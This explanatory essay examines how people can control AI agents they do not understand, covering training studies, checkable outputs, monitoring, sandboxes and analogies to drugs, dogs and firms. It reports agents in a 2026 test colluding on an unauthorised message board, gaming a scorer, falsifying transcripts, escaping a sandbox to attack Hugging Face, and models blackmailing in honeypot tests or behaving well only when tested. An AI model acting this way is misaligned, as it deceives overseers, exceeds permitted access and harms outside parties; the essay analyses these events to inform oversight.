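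The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact behavior is not. For example, we can predict that a certain day next July in Paris will probably be warmer than a day in January, even though we can't forecast its exact temperature. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, so this kind of forecast fails too.

Some think chaos might protect people from manipulation. If some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, it would be harder for a machine to gain precise, long-term control over a person. Single neurons can behave chaotically or non-chaotically, and nobody knows how much this affects what a whole brain does. The protection is also weaker than it sounds, because a manipulator doesn't have to predict a conversation a month ahead. It can watch how the person reacts and adjust, just as a driver can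 reach the airport without forecasting the traffic.

Chaos also makes an agent harder to predict, because its inputs come from markets, weather and people. Two identical copies that start the same task an hour apart may receive slightly different news, write different messages, get different replies, and end up doing quite different things. If the statistics are stable, a developer may still be able to forecast how often such an agent will misbehave, but can't predict when.

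## What control is possible without understanding

A developer who can forecast how often an agent will misbehave, but not when, has to be ready for it at any moment. The usual preparations are to train the agent to behave well, check its work, restrict what it can reach, monitor it and be able to switch it off. People can do some of each without knowing how the agent works, but a few depend on that knowledge far more than others.

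### What people could lose

Most definitions of "loss of control" concern control over the machine. Chin and colleagues' survey of the literature cites one under which people have lost control when their oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences may be catastrophic. Other definitions require the AI to actively undermine human control. If an agent misreads an instruction and wipes a hospital's records before anyone notices, people have lost control in the first sense but not the second, because the agent wasn't resisting them. Still other authors worry about a gradual loss, in which people become unable to command resources or influence events even though no machine seizes power.

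Chin and colleagues' own definition, the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, excludes goals that come about anyway. Nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it to happen. They list four things that a person or group needs to be in control:

- They can set goals, and change them when necessary.
- They have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- They have "requisite variety", which means enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way.
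- The parts of the system they rely on pursue sufficiently compatible goals.

Nothing on this list requires people to understand how a machine works inside. Sometimes one response is enough for every problem. Someone who can cut the power, and can accept the consequences, doesn't need a separate response to each thing the machine might do.

People can also keep control of what they care about without controlling the AI. If the hospital has a copy of its records that the agent can't reach, and staff who still know how to work on paper, it can recover no matter what caused the deletion. This works only for reversible harm, not for a leaked secret or a patient's death.

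### Shaping a model by training

Developers can train a model to behave better without knowing how it works, because gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight. But training selects for behaviour, and different inner causes can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a model refuses to blackmail anyone in 1,000 training cases. The table lists three possible reasons and how each would lead the model to behave in other situations.

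| Cause of the refusals | Practice cases | Pressure to falsify a safety record | Real chance to blackmail someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives weight to harming others | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The model has learned a rule against blackmail only | Refuses | May falsify it | Refuses |
| The model behaves well when it recognises a test | Refuses | May falsify it if it sees no test | May do it |

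If all three causes give refusal a probability of 0.99 in the practice cases, the loss is $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$ for each, so the training signal does not favour the first.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt at Anthropic to improve Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour in "honeypot" tests, which give a model a goal and a tempting but unethical way to reach it. The three tests offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. On average, the model misbehaved 22 percent of the time.

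The researchers first generated thousands of scenarios much like the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave, and trained the model on those. But misconduct fell only to 15 percent. They then generated new answers with extra instructions that encouraged the assistant to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation, and removed the instructions before training. With the best version of these answers, misconduct fell to about 3 percent. The assistant behaved well in both sets of examples, so the improvement came from the reasons it gave.

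In a third set of examples, a user faced a dilemma, such as whether to get round a rule for a good purpose, and the assistant, which faced no temptation itself, gave thoughtful advice. Training on these examples worked as well as the best honeypot training and used only a twenty-eighth as much text. Before training, a model had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. When the researchers left out this step, the misconduct rate was 19 percent, about 19 times as high as with it.

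These results fit the idea that explanations teach something broader than the narrow habit that bare refusals teach. But the researchers didn't identify the cause inside the model. The explanations were text addressed to the user, so the experiment doesn't establish that the model now refuses for the reasons it gives. More importantly, the advice also improved the model's score on a broad assessment unlike the honeypots, which training on bare refusals in test-like cases had not done.

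Kutasov and colleagues consider training on honeypots risky because it reduces misconduct on the test without much reducing misconduct in general. Similarly, giving pupils the exam questions in advance raises their marks, but the marks no longer measure what the pupils know. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on honeypots, hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

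Anthropic found a better remedy by using a rough theory of the character the model plays. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers inferred that the model was treating the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing it as a science fiction writer might. They therefore trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of which were about blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. The researchers didn't need to read the weights, but they did need to imagine correctly how the model was interpreting the scenario, and that method depends on the model being human-like in the relevant way.

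According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version of the study, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Claude Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96 percent of the time. But Anthropic accepts that its audits can't yet rule out a catastrophic act by a model working on its own. Its account of real cybersecurity incidents involving its models supports this caution, reporting that audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic looked in Claude Mythos 5's training for the cause of the model's biased reasoning and could not find a single one.

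### Checking results

People don't need to understand or trust a machine to use its answer when they can check the answer themselves. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. That check is just as reliable when the answer comes from a machine with harmful goals.

Computer-checked proofs extend this to hard mathematics. In a formal proof, every step is written in an exact language, and a checking program confirms that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a permitted rule. For example, a proof can infer "B" from "if A then B" and "A", but it fails the check if it infers "A" from "if A then B" and "B". The checker can be a fairly small program that people have examined thoroughly, even if the system that found the proof has billions of weights.

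In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI's computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The result is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. Five outside experts examined the proof and accepted it in November.

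After a computer has checked every step of a proof, an expert committee must still judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because the computer only confirms that the proof establishes that statement. For example, if someone sets out to prove that every number on a list is prime, but a mistake in the definitions makes the list empty, the proof will pass without showing anything about the intended numbers. The committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), also objected to something no proof checker tests for, the lack of proper credit for the earlier human work on which the proof rests.

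Most real tasks, such as running a hospital, have no exact test of success, and the consequences of a decision may take years to appear. Even where an exact test exists, many answers may pass it, and the machine picks which one people get. This is harmless when the task is to prove a fixed theorem, since any valid proof will do. But a program can pass every test its buyer thought of and also send the buyer's customer data to a stranger.

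Another weakness of checking an agent's work is that the agent may be able to reach the checker. A proof is a file that does nothing while the checker reads it, but an agent working on a computer might find the program that marks its work or the records that program relies on. OpenAI's agents tried to do this in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox that was supposed to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. METR and Redwood Research later investigated what the agents had done from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings.

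One agent concluded that it couldn't solve its task legitimately. On 8 July it set up an unauthorised message board, and within a few hours more than 50 other agents had posted there. They soon had a way to cheat on any task in the test. They wrongly reasoned that an automatic scorer would fail them if it detected the cheating, so they spent days trying to make it look legitimate. Some tried to alter records of their own actions. Others ended their own runs so that the rest could learn how the scorer worked.

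About 1,200 agents used the board. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The most common reason they gave in their chains of thought was to find out how the scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5 percent.

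Nobody is known to have predicted this particular sequence of events, but *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, argues that the incident closely matched what people worried about AI had long expected. For example, agents gathered knowledge and abilities that would be useful beyond the task at hand, as the instrumental convergence thesis suggests. But the agents were mainly trying to get a good score, and their training explains that more directly. OpenAI also couldn't have used the thesis to predict which agents would do this, or in which week.

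OpenAI had warning signs and did not have to rely on theory. Greenblatt notes that, by the company's own account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article that draws on OpenAI's reports, reports that an internal service the agents had misused became unstable and stopped on 4 July. A security response began the next day, three days before the new message board opened. The control loop therefore failed at least partly after the sensing stage, because people had evidence that something was wrong but did not act on it in time to prevent the attack.

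The builders of a sandbox don't have to understand the agent inside it, but they have to know every way out, including unintended ones. This is easier than understanding a neural network because people designed the computers, but large computer systems also contain connections that nobody remembers. The better the agent is at finding these connections, the more complete the builders' knowledge has to be.

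A barrier is less likely to hold against many agents than against one. Suppose a single attempt to get past it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If 1,200 agents make ten independent attempts each, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9999^{12{,}000}$, or about 70 percent. If the agents can exchange messages, one success is enough, because the agent that finds the way out can tell the others.

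### Reading the agents' reasoning afterwards

The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the original chains of thought, which were readable enough to show why agents had joined the attack, which agents had led parts of the work and what they were trying to hide. With only the agents' commands, the investigators would have found it much harder to tell whether the agents were trying to fool a scorer or harm Hugging Face. The case supports METR's earlier finding that a chain of thought can reveal a lot about elaborate plans.

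However, Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. They had worked out how to make a transcript show a false result for a command, and more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained such falsifications, but the falsifications the investigators saw were obvious trial runs. The agents also failed to alter the original source of the transcripts. Agents that set out to deceive the investigators might have left a much less useful record.

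The investigators also had far too much to read. Don't Worry About the Vase reports more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. At 30 seconds each, one person would need about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks, to read them. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. In one case, an AI's summary of a transcript did not make clear that the agent's behaviour had been malicious and deceptive. The investigators found no evidence that this was deliberate, but unintentional mistakes like this can also hide the information people most need.

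According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Greenblatt's main conclusion was that nobody has a good way to understand or oversee what large groups of agents are doing and trying to achieve. The investigation doesn't measure how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, because the agreement with the company excluded that question and anything outside the seven days it covered.

### Watching and stopping

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which a model could use tools. In the new system, small detectors check a model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish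 within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

This rule is a sensible way to deal with opacity because it stops agents when staff can't understand what they are doing. If staff had to prove misbehavior first, those agents would keep running. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models, and some work is also lost to false alarms.

日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but nobody stopped the job for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent layers to the barrier.

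In November the company described its new arrangements in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. As 日本時事新聞 summarises them, a model passes through three stages:

- During research, it has no access to the internet. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think that alignment alone can yet be relied on to prevent harm. Its strongest models continually try to break through the barriers, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.
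- During internal use, employees try the model on real work. It can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and relies more on the model's alignment, on automatic filters and on monitoring.
- After release, it also has to withstand users who want it to do harm. The company adds outside testing of its most capable models, and investigations of suspicious accounts.

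The 35-second limit speeds up only the last part of a response. In September, nearly all the delay came between when a person began to look and when the job stopped. Someone has to decide whether an unusual action is an attack, a fault or a harmless oddity, which is easier if they understand the agent. Even in 35 seconds, 1,000 agents each writing 100 tokens a second can produce 3.5 million tokens before the last one stops.

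OpenAI's other principle is to use several layers of protection in case one fails. If four layers each miss a tenth of dangerous acts, and their failures are unrelated, only one act in 10,000 gets past them all. But if a single weakness defeats all four layers in one case in 100, about one act in 100 gets through, which is about 100 times as many. An agent that gains control of the computers that hold both the barrier and the monitoring records would be such a weakness. The July agents tried to get past a barrier and alter records at the same time, so it would be a mistake to assume that the layers fail independently.

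Having strong models attack the barriers is a good way to find weaknesses that people would miss, but it works only if those models report what they find, which again depends on their alignment. The stages also show why isolation can't be enough on its own. A company isolates a model most strictly when the model does the least outside work, and relaxes the isolation so that the model can do more.

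### Yampolskiy's case against full control

Yampolskiy argued in 2020 that people cannot fully control an advanced AI. He distinguished four kinds of control and illustrated them with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, perhaps in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it looks for a safe place first. Under aligned control, it tries to work out what the passenger wants, and might drive on to a service station with a toilet. Under delegated control, it decides for itself what is best for the passenger, without waiting for the order.

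Explicit control is unsafe because people give orders without foreseeing all the consequences. Delegated control may be safe, but then the passenger isn't in control. The two kinds of control in between require the car to interpret the order, and the more it interprets, the less the passenger decides. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement combines complete safety with complete human control.

He also offers a short proof that no AI can carry out every possible order. If somebody orders an AI to disobey, it can obey only by disobeying, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order required. This is correct, but it is just as true of soldiers and waiters, and it doesn't stop anyone from managing them. An AI could ignore the few orders that refer to its own obedience without becoming any more dangerous. His broader case also relies on AI being unpredictable and impossible to verify, but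 results such as Rice's theorem don't rule out proofs about particular programs.

The trade-off is the better argument. Developers already face it, as OpenAI does when it moves a model out of isolation so that employees can use it. But the trade-off doesn't imply that people will lose control of anything important. A passenger who lets a taxi driver choose the route still controls the destination, provided that the driver is honest and the passenger can get out. Chin and colleagues similarly write that losing control at a lower level need not mean losing it at a higher one.

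Yampolskiy has therefore shown that full control of AI is impossible, but only in a sense so strict that people don't have full control over anything. Whether people can have enough control over AI depends on which decisions they hand over to it and whether they can take those decisions back.

### Drugs, dogs and companies

One reply to Yampolskiy is that people already manage many things they don't understand. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, although researchers still debate how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Doctors know what dose to give, what can go wrong and what to watch for during an operation. They learned this from experience and trials, which is also how developers learn about models.

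Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people who work with opaque, autonomous systems in medicine or war should think of themselves as handlers, like the handlers of working dogs. A handler can't read a dog's brain but trains with the dog, learns its strengths and limits, and remains responsible for what it does. Wood admits that machines differ from dogs in many ways and treats the comparison as a starting point.

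He also separates performance trust, which is confidence that a system is capable and reliable, from moral trust, which is confidence that it is sincere and ethical. A weapon that hits its target every time deserves performance trust, but it may take no account of civilians nearby. Most AI tests measure performance, so a good result doesn't justify moral trust.

Handling works best when a person can step in. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque system that identifies threats for a security service and wrongly flags an unarmed person. If an officer decides what happens next, they can check the video and see the mistake. If the same system controls a weapon, nobody may be able to stop it. Putting a person in charge doesn't help if they have too little time or information, or are used to accepting the machine's recommendations without question.

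Institutions are perhaps the closest comparison. No one understands everything that happens in a large company or an economy, but governments still influence them with laws, audits, taxes and fines. Some social theorists deny that this is control, because an outsider can only disturb such a system, not command it. Chin and colleagues reply that someone who observes a system and intervenes in ways that reliably bring about the desired result controls it, even if imperfectly.

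These examples show that people can control some things they don't understand. But each example depends on conditions that advanced AI may not meet, so the examples aren't evidence that people can control it.

One condition is that the thing being managed doesn't work against its managers, or isn't clever enough to succeed. A drug can't behave differently because it is in a trial. A dog may learn not to steal food while its owner is watching, but it can't alter the recording from the kitchen camera. AI models can recognise tests, and the July agents tried to alter records. Companies also hide things from inspectors, which is one reason regulators sometimes fail. But regulators are about as intelligent as the people they inspect, and nobody can assume that people will remain about as intelligent as the AI they oversee.

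Scale matters too. A dangerous dog is one animal, but a model can have many copies, and they aren't independent. They have the same weights, so an argument that persuades one will probably persuade many others. A fraud that needs 700 employees will probably fail, since employees differ and some are likely to object or talk. But during the Hugging Face attack, more than 90 percent of the agents active on the message board took part.

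The faster a system acts, the less chance people have to correct its mistakes. Companies act only as fast as people can meet and decide, and a drug usually harms patients one at a time, so doctors can notice a pattern and withdraw it. Wood and Rebera give high-frequency trading as an example of a system that runs too fast for any human to intervene. People have to set limits on such a system beforehand or let another machine enforce them, and that second machine may be opaque as well.

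The remaining difference is that drugs and dogs have longer track records than AI models. People have bred and trained dogs for thousands of years. If a trial gives a drug to 3,000 people and none of them dies from it, the true death rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 1,000. If a million more patients take it without a death, that limit falls to about 3 in a million. The evidence accumulates because the molecule stays the same, so what doctors learned about it last year still applies. A developer may replace a model within months, and what people learned about the old one applies to the new one only as far as the two are alike.

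Aviation and nuclear power use such records more formally in safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, adopts safety cases as a long-term aim. The company doubts it can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft, because of the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A developer training its most capable model so far has no earlier cases of quite the same kind, whereas an airline can rely on millions of earlier flights when it puts another aircraft of the same type into service.
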